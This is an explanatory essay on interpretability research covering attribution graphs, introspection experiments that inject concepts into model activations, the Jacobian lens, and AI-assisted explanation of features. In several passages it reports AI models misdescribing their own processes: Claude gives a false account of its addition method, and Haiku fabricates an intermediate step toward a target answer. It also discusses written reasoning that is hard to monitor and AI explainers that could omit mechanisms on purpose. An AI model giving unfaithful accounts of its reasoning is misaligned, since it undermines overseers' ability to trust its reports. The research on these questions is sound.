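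When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. Nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1, and the graph for this longer conversation contained the same two routes.

Claude's account would be a good way to check the sum, but it wrongly describes how the network added the numbers. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, while its circuits for addition developed separately. A model can therefore explain a method it doesn't use, much as people sometimes sincerely give reasons that didn't influence their choices.

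The explanation of the last-digit route also held up in a journal citation. The same feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in a reference to volume 36 of *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. Adding 1959 to the journal's volume number gives the year, which for volume 36 is 1995. When the researchers substituted a feature for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The explanation therefore does more than fit one sum, since it correctly predicted the effect of a change in a different setting.

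Even so, it is not a complete account of how language models add. Lindsey and colleagues cite other researchers who describe arithmetic in such models as a collection of rules of thumb, and others who found that the models arrange numbers along a spiral and add them by a kind of rotation. These accounts may describe different models, or different parts of the same process.

### What the successes leave out

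Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They chose their published examples from these successes, and write that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs also don't explain how the model moves information from one word to another, which is a large part of what it does.

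The figure of a quarter is an informal estimate for one model and one version of the method, so it doesn't mean that people understand a quarter of Claude. It is still useful, because researchers seldom say how often they failed. The team also warns that finding nothing dangerous in a model would be only weak evidence that it was safe, since their tools could easily have missed the mechanism that mattered.

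Practice has also improved. A trained person can pick out the main mechanisms in a good graph in under ten minutes and usually get the overall picture within two hours, though testing it takes longer. Researchers have got further with much smaller networks. They have worked out how some one-layer networks do clock arithmetic, although similar networks turned out to use a different method. The difficulty seems to grow with the number of parts and the number of things they do at once, rather than appearing as a barrier when a system becomes as clever as its investigators.

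### Can a model detect its own states?

Claude's account of its addition was wrong, but a model might still report other internal states correctly. Conversation alone can't establish this, because models learn from human writing about thoughts and feelings and may be imitating it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore changed a model's internal state and checked whether its reports changed to match.

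He gave Claude a request to talk about a word, such as "bread", and recorded its activations, the numbers a network produces while it processes text. He then subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that roughly represents bread. Next, he told Claude that researchers might inject a thought into it, added the pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if Claude said yes before mentioning the word and then named the right concept.

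Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the injection was at the best strength and place in the network. The ordinary commercial models he tested, including Opus 4.1, gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so it wasn't simply becoming more agreeable. But when he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the injections, it seemed to notice the concept in just 2 of 50 answers.

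In another test, Lindsey made Claude appear to have answered a question with the irrelevant word "bread". When asked about it, Claude said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into Claude's earlier activations, Claude said it had meant the word and made up a reason. Its judgement of what it had meant to say evidently depended partly on its earlier internal state, though in the second case Lindsey had altered that state.

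Two other teams studied models whose inner workings anyone can inspect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two very large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, before and after the researchers removed a pattern of activity that makes it refuse requests. Each figure for the two large models comes from the single layer that gave the highest result, and the best layer for noticing was not always the best for naming.

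| Model | Reported an injection when there was one | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The models detected injected concepts much more often than they identified them correctly. In 3,542 of the 4,733 cases where Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple." Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is odd and then guesses the concept.

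Some of the detections may not be real. With one of the stronger injections, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also said yes in 16% of coherent answers when asked whether it detected Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. In the same conditions, it reported injected thoughts more often than it gave these answers, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole effect.

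*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced the circuit in Gemma and found "gate" features that make the model answer no by default when asked whether it detects an injected thought. An injection activates features earlier in the network, which suppress the gates and allow the model to answer yes. Before its developers trained it to act as an assistant, the model claimed to detect a thought in 42% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. This suggests that the assistant training taught it to tell the two kinds of trial apart.

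Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether this amounts to introspection. In Lindsey's main experiment, the injected trials were also the only unusual ones, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the model's activations unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama still chose injection too often, and Qwen mostly said nothing had happened.

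Singh and colleagues could not run this test on Claude, because only Anthropic has access to its activations. Lindsey had found that Opus 4.1 could copy a sentence correctly while also naming a concept he had injected as it read, which is some evidence that it can separate the injected concept from the text. Singh and colleagues claim only that nobody has yet shown a model representing its own states as its own, not that models are incapable of introspection. The gates in Gemma might work as simply as a smoke alarm, which reliably signals smoke without representing itself as an alarm.

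So a model's report can depend on what is happening inside it, though Claude's story about carrying the 1 apparently did not. But such reports are unreliable and cannot yet replace an outside investigation.

### What a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a reason why a model can report some of its internal states and not others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary, the lens measures how much a small change in the activations would raise the model's chance of producing that word now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. This identifies concepts that the model could readily put into words, even if it never does.

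Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, deeper in the network, "seven", although neither word appeared in the text. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered, and when the researchers replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

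Gurnee and colleagues then split the model's full pattern for a concept into the part readable with the lens and the rest. The readable part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the pattern. When they replaced it with another concept's readable part, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they replaced the rest at the same strength.

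The model therefore seems unable to report most of what goes on inside it. This might explain Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about addition, if the circuits it uses to add lie mostly outside the reportable part, but the sport experiment doesn't test that. The lens, in its basic form, can also find only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment.

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory that information becomes conscious in the brain when many processes can use it. Gurnee and colleagues compare the model with the brain only in function and take no position on whether the model experiences anything. They asked for outside criticism, and Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, say that the report changed partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the work that reproduces a small example on an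 open model, concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has experiences.

An easier way to follow a model is to read the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer. This helps only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer, but Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku started from a target answer and invented an intermediate result that would lead to it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

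### Using AI to explain AI

One person working full-time would need 250 years to spend one minute on each of the 30 million features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's replacement model. Researchers therefore use language models to help label them.

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-4 passages of text along with how strongly a neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model, had responded to each word. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. A second copy of GPT-4 used only this description to predict the neuron's responses to other text, and the researchers scored the description by how well the predictions matched the real responses. They did this for all 307,200 neurons. Most descriptions scored badly, and only a little over 1,000 neurons had one that accounted for most of their behaviour.

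More recent programs try to trace circuits automatically as well. *ADAG* (2026) describes one that traces a model's computation, sorts the parts into groups and writes a description of each group. The researchers tested it on questions such as the one about Dallas, whose circuits people had already worked out by hand, so they could compare the results. They also scored its descriptions against human ones, using the best of 20 attempts by the language model. A machine can easily generate many attempts, but picking the best one helps only if the score measures the right thing.

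A poor explanation can get a high score. A description may predict when a feature is active without explaining what the feature does, just as the chip's transistors tracked the brightness of a pixel without setting it. If the models that write and test a description are of the same kind, they may also misinterpret its words in the same way. The introspection experiments also relied on AI judges. Lindsey used Claude Sonnet 4 to decide which answers counted as successes, and Lederman and Mahowald used Claude 3 Haiku.

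People can estimate how often the judge is wrong by checking a sample of such judgements by hand. For claims about mechanisms they have a better test, because they can experiment on the network. If an AI system claims that a group of features represents Texas, a researcher can replace those features with ones for California and see whether the network's answer changes to Sacramento. The test doesn't depend on trusting whoever proposed the explanation.

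However, no program can yet certify an explanation the way Lean's kernel certifies a proof. One successful swap supports one claim about one prompt, and an explainer could pass every test people thought of while leaving out, by mistake or on purpose, something they had no reason to look for. Having several models criticise one another's explanations would help only where their mistakes differ.

These tools could help people understand a system as capable as themselves, because nobody would have to examine every part. An AI system could search millions of features for the few that explain a particular answer, and a person could test those. The person would still have to choose which answers to investigate.
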